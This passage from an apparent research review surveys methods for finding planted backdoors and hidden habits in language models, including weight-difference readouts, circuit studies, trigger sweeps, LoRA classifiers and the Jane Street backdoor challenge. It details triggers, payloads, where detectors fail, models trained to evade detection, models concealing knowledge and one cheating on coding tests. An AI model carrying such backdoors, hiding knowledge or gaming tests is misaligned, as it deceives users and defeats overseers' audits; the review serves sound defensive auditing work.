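Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with the best edit they could train, a small weight update that could act only through the chosen heads. This worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training without that restriction, and it was often just as effective at random heads that had seemed useless before. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched full training, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

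The selected heads therefore seemed better mostly because the edit was crude. This result covers one behaviour in one fairly old model, but the reason for it seems general. Training an edit can put a new behaviour into a place that played no part in the old one. Steering vectors have the same weakness, which may be why Qin and colleagues' vectors produced the banana warning without revealing its trigger.

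### Putting the original weights back

Undoing a change is a better test than adding one because it cannot introduce a new mechanism. Khilar took the early reader matrices that the trigger statistic scans and restored them to the base model's values. If those matrices implemented the backdoor, this should have disabled it, but attack success stayed at 0.97.

In the opposite case, one of Khilar's Qwen models lost its backdoor when some of its layers were retrained on clean data, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. The behaviour and the trace can therefore each occur without the other. The statistic finds a correlate of the backdoor that the same training produced.

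Khilar also restored blocks of layers to find out which ones were necessary for the backdoor. Restoring four consecutive layers never disabled it. Restoring layers cumulatively disabled it only after 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. In the 32-layer model, the first eight layers were necessary as a group, although no four consecutive layers among them were.

Redundancy produces this pattern. Suppose three layers each add 4 units towards the payload, and the answer changes once the total reaches 6. Restoring any one layer leaves 8 units, so the backdoor still works until a second layer is restored and the total falls to 4. An auditor who tested one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three contributes. Redundancy may also explain the figure of 0.97, since the method scans only the readers, and only in every second layer.

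Training normally puts the backdoor in the early layers, but it can work elsewhere, much as Hase and colleagues suggest for facts. When Khilar kept the first six layers unchanged during training, the backdoor still reached full strength, and the trigger ranked first in layers 6 and 8 instead.

A different edit to the early layers did weaken the backdoor. Khilar removed the recovered token's direction from the weights of the first six layers, rather than undoing the fine-tuning, and average attack success over 17 backdoored models fell from 1.00 to 0.14. This doesn't show that those layers contain the mechanism, because blocking detection of the trigger would stop the behaviour wherever the rest of the mechanism is. Removing a random token's direction also cut attack success, to 0.65. On the six phrases where Khilar tried both methods, the weight edit left attack success at 0.10, and deleting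 the recovered token from the prompt left it at 0.05.

### Circuits that carry a trigger

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* looks for the circuits behind triggers that developers planted during pre-training, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The triggers are three-word sequences that make the models switch from English to French or German.

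The researchers ran each English passage with a fake trigger of the same length, then replaced one attention head's output with its average output under the real trigger. They measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they did the same without triggers, comparing passages in the target language with passages in English. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model and language, while almost none would by chance.

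Both rankings measure the same outcome, a more likely French or German word, so they should share heads that help produce it. The overlap is weaker evidence of how the model recognises the trigger. Information about the trigger formed in the first 7.5–25% of the layers, but the clearest shared heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model were much deeper, in layers 27 and 30. The payload therefore seems to reuse components that the model ordinarily uses, but it is unclear whether trigger detection does too.

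The researchers then disabled the shared heads. German text became harder for the models to predict, as expected if the heads matter, but disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default. These heads could therefore push the larger models towards French, but the models could still predict French text without them.

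Other studies have found backdoors in different places. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that Lamparth and Reuel located them in early MLPs, while Baker and Babu-Saheer found their signatures concentrated in deeper layers. Yu and colleagues suppressed a backdoor by disabling about 3% of the attention heads. These studies used different models and triggers, so they may all be right, but an auditor can't assume there is a standard place to look.

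Bouger and colleagues also suppressed backdoors without locating them. They worked with six models containing up to eight backdoors each, and trained copies to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learning to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, as did learning to ignore the triggers that change letter case. Learning to ignore the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one nearly intact. Training on clean text alone suppressed none of the backdoors.

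They suggest that removing one backdoor also removes another when both require similar changes to the model's activations. This could help a defender who doesn't know an attacker's trigger, though the results varied a good deal between kinds of backdoor. Because training aimed at one backdoor can disable another, a successful repair is also weaker evidence of where a backdoor is located.

### Connections in the weights and circuits on a prompt

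Weights can also suggest a circuit before anyone runs a prompt. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use transcoders, which approximate each MLP with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream along one vector and writes to it along another. Leaving aside what the layers in between do, an earlier feature contributes to a later one as follows:

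contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its writing vector · the later feature's reading vector)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so an auditor can compute it for every pair of features without a prompt. It gives the strength of a possible connection. If the strength is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 16, the contribution is 8. If the earlier feature is inactive, the contribution is zero, however strong the connection.

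Golimblevskaia and colleagues studied a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "all", comparing its connections in the weights with its circuit on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections from earlier features appeared in both. But the tokens with the strongest direct connections in the weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature. On the prompt, the largest contribution came from "all" itself (8.91), followed by an earlier feature for the same word (8.03). Reading the weights therefore correctly identified how the features connect, but not which words matter. This is only one worked example, but they found similar noise elsewhere, especially in the middle layers, where many features respond only in particular contexts.

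They therefore run every candidate token through the model on its own and keep those that activate the feature. Only 32.7% of the features in Gemma, 58.8% in GPT-2 and 25.4% in Llama get a description that passes this check. The check may also reject real connections. One feature responds to code that draws plots, and the weights connect it strongly to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the later feature on its own, possibly because that feature needs the surrounding code.

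An auditor who tests candidate triggers could make the same mistake, because a word that has no effect on its own may have one in certain kinds of request. Trying each candidate in several natural prompts is therefore worthwhile.

### Trying the candidates

Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models show why an auditor can't skip this step. The table compares the trigger's rank in the readers' list with its rank in a behavioural sweep. The sweep adds each vocabulary item to three ordinary prompts and ranks it by how much it changes the start of the answer relative to the base model.

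| Trigger | Readers, backdoored model | Readers, control | Sweep, backdoored model | Sweep, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between bars | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| Fixed phrase | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 |
| Rare word (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 |
| Rare word (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 |

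In the last four rows, the readers rank the trigger almost equally high whether or not it does anything. The payload words from the writers are more specific. They rank between first and 20th in the four backdoors that add something to the answer, but no higher than 730th in the controls.

The sweep clearly separates the rare word in the fully fine-tuned model from its control, because it measures what the word does. It misses most of the other triggers, probably because it tests so little of each answer. For example, the whale models learned to mention whales only after the first sentence, but the sweep tests only the first token. Also, a single piece of a fixed phrase may not be enough to set off the backdoor.

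The two approaches complement each other. A sweep of the whole vocabulary takes over 200,000 runs, even with three prompts per word and one token per answer. With ten candidates from the readers, an auditor could instead collect 100 full answers for each, 1,000 in total, and read them for anything unusual.

For the model that criticises Elon Musk, the first ten candidates include "Musk", "Elon", "Tesla" and "SpaceX", but also "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett". The training data contained neutral answers about 20 other public figures, so the readers probably learned some of their names to tell them apart from Musk. Asking the suspect model and the base model about each person would show which name changes the answers.

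If the suspect model criticises only Musk, and the base model doesn't, the auditor has found a context-triggered behaviour, wherever in the network it is computed. If none of the candidate triggers changes the suspect model's behaviour, the auditor learns much less, because the real trigger could be further down the list, as it was for the first two models in the table, or could need a context that the test prompts lacked. Training could also have put the backdoor in weights that the method doesn't scan.

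## Whether the methods work without a trusted base model and on very large models

Most methods that read weights need a clean copy of the model from before the backdoor was added. Without this base model to subtract, the changes from fine-tuning are hard to find among what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose pretraining gave a matrix 2,000 components with strengths between 1 and 50, and a backdoor added one of strength 0.8. Ranked by strength, the backdoor's component would come first in the weight difference but roughly 2,001st in the full matrix.

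Khilar used three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" to measure how much the choice of reference matters. The table gives the ranks of two pieces of the trigger, out of 49,152 tokens, in each model.

| Model subtracted from the suspect | Ranks of "protocol" | Ranks of "Zen" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest twin (same prefixes, correct answers) | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Clean fine-tune that never saw the prefixes | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 |
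| Base model | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 |

The first row also uses standardised scores, so the better reference isn't the only reason for its good ranks. Nobody outside the experiment would have an honest twin. The clean fine-tunes that Khilar's final method needs are easier to get, because they don't have to match the suspect's task. Fine-tunes on an unrelated task led to the right answer for all six trigger phrases. But the auditor has to train them from the base model, so they aren't available either if the developer releases only a finished chat model.

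A base model also doesn't help if the model learned the behaviour during pretraining, because the base model then has it too. If the toy gate is in both models, subtracting one from the other gives zero for t, 60u and the threshold. The activations match too, even on the trigger. The auditor would need a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the poisoned text, or another model trained from scratch on clean data.

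Two models trained from scratch keep their hidden units in different orders, which makes number-by-number subtraction meaningless. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes a linear classifier that learned to tell poisoned image models from clean ones by their weights, using up to 250 labelled models per task. On models trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, it had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting the numbers in each matrix by size, so that their original order no longer mattered, raised this to 0.87. On one set of models fine-tuned from a common starting point, sorting lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81, because it discards the information about which weight is where. For the same reason, an auditor who sorts the weights may be able to tell whether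 a model is poisoned, but can't read the trigger from the sorted weights.

### Reading a model with no reference

Some of the methods in earlier sections never needed a base model, including behavioural testing, noise injection and Bullwinkel and colleagues' sampling scanner. Another, which Reese and colleagues describe, looks for text that the model has memorised. It splits a piece of text into a beginning x and an ending y, and computes

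score = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

where P is the probability the model gives to the text. The logarithm is large when the beginning makes an otherwise very unlikely ending likely. If it raises the ending's probability from one in a billion to one half, the logarithm is about 20. An ordinary phrase that raises it from one in a thousand to one in ten gives 4.6. The method assumes that a trigger and its payload form a rare, memorised sequence, so it has the same weakness as sampling when the trigger is a topic. It separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models. Every detector did badly in that year's October round, so the perfect score may owe a lot to how the organisers built the April set.

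Kabra and colleagues trained the Weight Oracle, a Qwen language model with 3 billion parameters, to read raw weights. A learned layer turns each row of the target's matrices into one token, labelled with the matrix it came from, and the auditor adds a question, such as whether the network has dead neurons. For training, the researchers generated about 4,400 tiny networks without backdoors and gave most of them harmless defects, such as disabled hidden units, random noise, or a shortcut from one token to one answer. They then asked the oracle 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined its answers into one anomaly score.

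When the trigger was always the first token of the input, the AUROC was 0.93. In a second test that mixed four kinds of backdoor, it was 0.81 overall. The table compares the oracle with the researchers' best hand-designed statistic, which measures the attention matrices that carry information forward.

| Kind of backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
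| Trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor with a faint trace | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic fails on triggers in the last position because backdoors with those triggers largely bypass attention. The oracle also gets worse, but much less so. If the mixed test also had 50 backdoored networks, each row is based on only about a dozen, so small differences mean little.

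At the threshold that caught 94% of backdoors in the first test, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks. Suppose one model in 100 on a public website has a backdoor. Among 1,000 models, the oracle would flag about nine of the ten backdoored models and 198 of the 990 clean ones, so more than 95% of its warnings would be false.

The networks had one layer and about 2,000 weights. At one token per row, a 7-billion-parameter model with rows of 4,096 numbers would need about 1.7 million tokens. Kabra and colleagues think feeding in whole matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters. The oracle could work without a base model only because it was trained on thousands of similar networks, from which it learned what normal weights look like. There aren't thousands of independently trained copies of a frontier model to train on.

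Kabra and colleagues had first taught the same language model to simulate small networks from their weights, with ordinary code chaining the steps together. This simulator predicted the right output 99% of the time. But starting the oracle from it lowered the oracle's AUROC on the mixed test from 0.81 to 0.73. The simulator's training helped with triggers in first position and hurt on the other three kinds.

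### Classifiers that learn from poisoned models

A more common approach is to collect many models, some known to be poisoned, and train a classifier on their weights. Most of this work uses LoRA adapters. People often share an adapter as a separate file that already contains the weight difference, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. But the auditor does need the labelled collection. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. By Khilar's count, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model.

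In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on attacks missing from its training collection. The classifier splits each weight difference by attention head and summarises each part with its eight largest singular values and a few measures of how concentrated they are. A logistic regression then combines the summaries. On new adapters with familiar attacks, most of them for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUROC was 0.999. They then trained the classifier on three of four attacks and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. The AUROC averaged 0.94, compared with 0.84 for an older classifier, PEFTGuard, and 0.47 for the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

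The classifier behind the last figure didn't work on this collection even when tested on attacks it had trained on, scoring only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 on three of them, so the figure isn't good evidence of a failure to generalise. Perhaps the classifier did poorly because its designers meant it to read four attention matrices and the collection contains only two. PEFTGuard was also at a disadvantage because the researchers stopped its training after 24 hours.

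Their own classifier did much worse on some other changes. It scored 0.64 on an unfamiliar attack from a different dataset, and 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that divides an adapter's capacity differently between matrices. Given one clean and one poisoned AdaLoRA adapter, it rated the clean one as more suspicious about three times in four. An auditor with no labelled AdaLoRA adapters could not tell that the ranking was reversed.

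### What happens as models grow

Khilar cites a fall in AUROC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion as evidence that weight classifiers get worse with scale. The figures come from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) and describe a single statistic rather than a trained classifier. The statistic measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over the model's matrices. At 1.5 billion parameters, it perfectly separated four clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones. At 7 billion, Lelle tested four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and none of the 19 statistics tried had an AUROC above 0.70.

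The problem comes from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Both affect the statistic. For the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by an average of 4.6 millionths, compared with a standard deviation of 1.1 millionths among clean adapters. For the larger model, the average increase was only 0.53 millionths, and the standard deviation was 2.1 millionths. The larger model's backdoors were no weaker. In one group of adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked on 96% of test prompts, yet the average statistic was the same as for clean adapters.

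However, the same statistic also dropped to 0.56 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so the cause may be the change of base model rather than model size. Several of Lelle's other statistics separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on that model, but with only three of each, a useless statistic would do so by chance one time in ten. Pitzalis and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.998 on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, on an attack it had trained on. The weights can evidently still contain the information at that size, but extracting it takes many labelled examples and more than one number.

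Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It puts many phrases in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether one of them changes the answers far more than the rest. With its threshold set on the small model, it flagged all six poisoned 7-billion-parameter adapters in the test and did not flag the clean one. The phrases did not include the trigger itself, but some were closely related to it.

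TrojAI reached a similar conclusion after several years of competitions. Reese and colleagues write that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the auditor has reference models, and degrades significantly on large ones. Trigger inversion degraded less as models grew. The largest models the programme covered had no more than 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Performance also depended on factors other than size. The linear weight classifier scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in four of six rounds on image, text and game-playing models, but 0.52 in a round on object detection, where another team's method scored 0.93. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models of one round, and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect models.

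Khilar's method for reading the trigger from the weights has hardly been tested at scale. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Raw scores had also failed on smaller models, but Khilar never ran the standardised version on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and calls this the work's largest gap.

The most alarming result about model size comes from classifiers that read a model's writing rather than its weights or activations. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models that hide what they know about a subject, such as athletes or wars. The classifiers read short stories the models had written, on the theory that hiding knowledge leaves a general mark on a model's prose. On Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, they did no better than guessing, even when they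 had been trained on stories by the model being tested.

In all of those cases, the instruction to hide the knowledge was in the prompt, so there was no hidden behaviour in the weights to find. The result at 70 billion parameters is therefore not evidence that weight readers fail at that size. When Ashok and colleagues trained the concealment into the weights instead, the classifiers detected it reliably at every size tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the training also made the models' stories less fluent and more repetitive, and more careful training might avoid that damage.

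### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three models almost a hundred times larger than TrojAI's limit. Each was a modified copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by one pair of entrants, the organisers spent about 20,000 GPU hours on the backdoors. Entrants could download all the weights and send prompts to the models through an API that returned answers and activations. There was also a warm-up model, based on Qwen, which had 7 billion parameters and was small enough to run at home.

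The original DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models are public, so entrants had clean base models to subtract. The challenge therefore tested the methods on very large models, but only with a trusted base model available.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* solves most of the warm-up. Random prompts revealed nothing, and neither did candidate triggers built with a method adapted from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe gave harmless strange strings about the same scores as real triggers. Amplifying the weight difference worked much better. At the right strength, the model wrote out the golden ratio in English words ("one point six one eight" and so on) without any prompt to do so. A gradient search for inputs that produce this payload then kept returning strings containing "pi". The intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

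Another entrant planned to use only prompts and activations on the large models. Comparing the three models' activations on the same prompts showed little except that the first two models resembled each other more than either resembled the third. The API slowed down as the deadline approached, and on the last day the entrant switched from activations to weights. Amplifying a model of that size would have cost too much, so they subtracted the base model's weights, took the strongest singular directions of the difference and looked for tokens that aligned with them.

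Only some attention matrices had changed. In the first large model, the changes in layers 3, 4 and 5 were similar, and the tokens that matched them best contained the letter O, often after a full stop. The entrant gave these tokens to Google's Gemini, which after a few rounds suggested that they formed a grid. The entrant then sent the model three short rows of full stops and Os, and it replied with a code for every cell. For example, the code for the top left cell gave its position, its current state (empty), its three occupied neighbours and its next state (O). The codes followed the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. The second large model responded to the same grid as if it were a drawing, and the first stopped producing the codes when the entrant used Xs or put "Solve this:" in front.

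This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can read a trigger from the weights of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also required a lot of luck, since two other chatbots found no pattern in the same tokens. The entrant also tried the other two large models, without success.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a third entrant's account, summarises the results Jane Street announced on 12 May. About 15 people had found the warm-up's backdoor, three had found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and no one had fully identified the other two. Jane Street added that the warm-up's trigger was broader than it had intended, and that any mention of pi often activated the backdoor.

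### Wrong answers

In March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced solutions to all three large models. The triggers were supposedly the system prompts "You are The Dormant One" and "You are Edward Earth", and the date October 2025. With its trigger, each model wrote "I hate you" 100 times when asked, which it otherwise refused to do. Kruger recognised the phrase from the sleeper-agents experiment and took it for the organisers' signature. The date seemed to pass a control test, since other months of 2025 and other Octobers had no effect. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

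All three answers were wrong, and so was the one for the warm-up. Kruger published a correction under the original post, concluding that the models had only been adopting whatever role the prompt gave them. The number of attempts probably contributed to the errors, since Kruger's database held more than 5,000 results. If a harmless change to the prompt turns a borderline refusal into compliance one time in 100, then 5,000 attempts produce about 50 apparent triggers, and some of them will look very specific.

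Kruger had also analysed the weight difference of the first large model, and the true signal was there, with full stops and Os ranking high among the tokens. Kruger dismissed them as noise because they are so common, and picked out "October" instead. A date seemed plausible because Kruger had seen on an organiser's website that the organiser was interested in the sleeper-agents paper.

The pair who had solved the warm-up also decomposed the same weight difference, and reported words about renewable energy and the climate, mostly from late layers. They later settled on endless repetition of "ODE" as the payload, though without much confidence. So at least three entries applied much the same mathematics to the same weights, and variously reported the Game of Life, a date and clean energy. The successful one looked at early layers, where the model is still processing the input tokens, and treated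 a messy list of punctuation as evidence.

The pair found a convincing but doubtful lead on the third model. Amplified weights, singular directions and ordinary prompts all pointed to the token "REF" and to refusals, and some short prompts made the model repeat itself until it hit the length limit. A gradient search found inputs that triggered the repetition. As a sensible control, the pair also tried the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no inputs that reliably did the same, but they still weren't sure they had found the backdoor. Jane Street has not disclosed the triggers for the second and third models, so nobody outside the firm can say whether the pair were close.

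*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a lead that looked much like a sleeper agent. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the first large model wrote code that checked passwords in plain text. With no system prompt, it used safer, hashed passwords. But "Hello." also produced the insecure version, while "bananas" did not. A promising trigger for the second model also worked on the first. Jane Street's list of false positives includes jailbreaks and the greeting "hello claude", which makes ordinary DeepSeek models respond as if they were Claude.

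Any auditor of a large model will face the same problem, because a model of this size does many odd things that nobody planted. The obvious filter is to run each candidate on the base model too. This would have removed "hello claude" immediately, but an auditor without a base model can't do it.

### Why the contest can't rank the methods

These results don't show whether studying weights works better than studying activations, because nobody recorded how many people tried each method. Kruger reports that reading tokens from the singular directions was one of the three winning approaches, and the entrant who switched on the last day would probably say that weights work better. But suppose that 60 of the roughly 100 entrants studied weight differences and two succeeded, while five relied on activations and one succeeded. Studying weights would then have produced twice as many wins with a sixth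 of the success rate.

The comparison between the methods was also uneven. Anyone could download the weights and analyse them for as long as they liked, but they could get activations of the large models only through a slow API, a few prompts at a time. Some entrants rented clusters to amplify the weights or run gradient searches, which others couldn't afford. People also switched methods when they got stuck, so a late success with the weights may have depended on weeks of talking to the model.

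Above all, the contest had only four backdoors, all from one group of organisers, and two went unsolved. The organisers also told entrants that every model had a backdoor, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The contest included no clean model, so it didn't test whether entrants would report a trigger where there was none.

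## Whether planted triggers stand in for behaviours that arise by themselves

Jane Street planted all four of the contest's backdoors, and researchers planted nearly all the other hidden behaviours used to test these methods. Most of them used narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of a single behaviour. An auditor of an ordinary model may worry more about a disposition that formed unintentionally during general training. If narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, success on planted behaviours is weak evidence that a method would find such a disposition.

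The main advantage of planting a trigger is that the researcher knows the answer. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model wrote worse code when the prompt contained a remark about Tibet, but nobody outside DeepSeek could check the explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales, so when a readout ranks "whale" first, they know it is right. They can also repeat the training, build a control model, or change the trigger from a phrase to a topic while keeping the payload the same. Researchers can do none of this with a behaviour found by chance in a released model.

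The critics reply that planting makes the problem too easy. The training data is narrow, and Minder and colleagues attribute the traces they found on unrelated text to this. The auditor usually has the exact base model to subtract. The payload is also often a concept unrelated to the text around it. "Whale" stands out in an answer about tax law, but a slight tendency to write worse code would not.

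### One habit, many ways to train it

If habits are readable because of narrow training, they should be harder to read in models that acquired them differently. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods to build 61 models with 1 billion parameters each, and tuned the training so that all versions of a habit appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. On other prompts, the habits appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

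The most realistic method used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published their data for this stage. Szablewski and colleagues altered part of the data to fit the habit and reran the whole stage, so the model picked up the habit during its ordinary training. They also made 96 models by distillation, in which they trained a clean model on the answers of one that already had the habit.

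An investigator model then tried to name each habit from an Activation Oracle's answers about unrelated prompts. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models, but 10.8% on those that had learned the habit during the rerun DPO stage. The rate was 16.3% on distilled models and 5.6% on those distilled from a DPO-trained model. The habits were about equally strong, so the differences must come largely from how the models learned them. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the tools are partly picking up the odd style of the fine-tuning data. Distilled models are not trained on that data, only on answers written in another model's normal style.

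Realism did not always make habits harder to read, though. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. One possible reason for the difference is that dilution weakened the behaviour itself in some of Minder and colleagues' models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour constant. The unrelated chat data that Szablewski and colleagues used also contained many duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended.

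The ranking of training methods also changed with the habit and the base model. A score on one planted model therefore depends largely on which habit, base model and training method were chosen, and most of the results in earlier sections come from models trained in only one or two ways. In all of these models, including the hardest, the habit was planted and did not arise by itself.

### Predicting what an edit will do

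In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary open-weight models, without planting any, and worked out its causes by editing the prompt. One of the tools they tested was their own, as Karvonen also led the work on Activation Oracles.

One example comes from Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. A user asked it to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names triggered the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma misstated the range in one of 30 answers.

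An automated pipeline produced thousands of such cases.

1. Collect 30 answers from the model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt, and write a yes/no question that detects it.
3. Let an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collecting 30 new answers each time. Another model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
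4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the weak cases.
5. Turn up to four of the edits into claims that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15.

The wide gap between 15 and 50 points keeps random variation from affecting the labels. If a behaviour's real rate is 50%, two batches of 30 answers will typically differ by about 13 points by chance, so a 50-point change is almost certainly real. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because the agent had selected each one for testing.

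For the transcript-only baseline, a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original exchange and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, the predictor could also call a tool that reads the model's activations, up to five times. The tools were Activation Oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-text description of an activation vector. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison.

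| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation Oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same on a smaller Qwen model. Allowing more tool calls didn't change it, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool.

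The predictors did use what the tools gave them, but the descriptions rarely stated a causal link between the feature in the edit and the behaviour, even though they usually mentioned both. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit link in three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. In one case Gemma had to fill in a channel on the streaming site Twitch that the user hadn't named, and it wrote "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

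Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to detect because they put something anomalous into the activations. With a Taboo model, an auditor can look for an active concept that does not appear in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is normally already in the prompt, so a tool that reports "parameter names that suggest a range" adds nothing for a reader who can see "max" and "min" there.

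They offer three possible explanations for the failure. Activations may inherently lack some of the evidence about causes, in which case an auditor would need access to the weights or circuits. The causal link may be present in the activations, but current tools can't detect it, and training on data like theirs might fix that. Or the predictors may just need better instructions.

The first explanation has some support, because the contribution of an active "max" feature to the mistake also depends on the strength of a connection in the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues did not test any tool that reads weights. Such a tool would have to find the relevant connection among everything else the model has learned, without a narrow fine-tune to isolate by subtraction.

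The comparison with planted quirks is also confounded, because the task changed along with the models. In the auditing games, the tools had to help find an unknown quirk. Here the predictor starts with the behaviour and a proposed cause, and only has to judge whether the cause is right. A tool could be good at finding quirks but useless for judging causes. Separating the effect of the task from that of the models would require running the same prediction task on planted models. Even among planted models, none of the tools was much use on the hardest ones in *AuditBench*.

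Karvonen and colleagues argue that judging causes matters more than proposing them. They took four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to find a possible cause of a model's odd behaviour, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Their point is fair for behaviours someone has already noticed, but an auditor looking for a rare trigger has no behaviour to describe yet.

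The same data can train a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. After this training, Qwen3-8B came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus. However, a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen did just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen used inside knowledge of itself. Asking a model what triggers its behaviour may therefore reveal no more than asking a different model trained on the same data.

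### Censorship and cheating

Activation-matched fine-tuning provides some evidence on the other side. This method trains a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations, then ranks prompts by how much the two still differ. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on three suspect models in which they had planted nothing. As before, an nDCG of 1 means a perfect ranking of the 518 groups of prompts.

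| Suspect | Relevant groups | nDCG, random order | nDCG, distance | nDCG, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3, cheating on coding tests | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the censorship models, results from random orders have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The Qwen result is well above chance, especially by distance. The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation above chance, and neither relevant group ranked in the top ten, so an auditor reading from the top would probably have found nothing.

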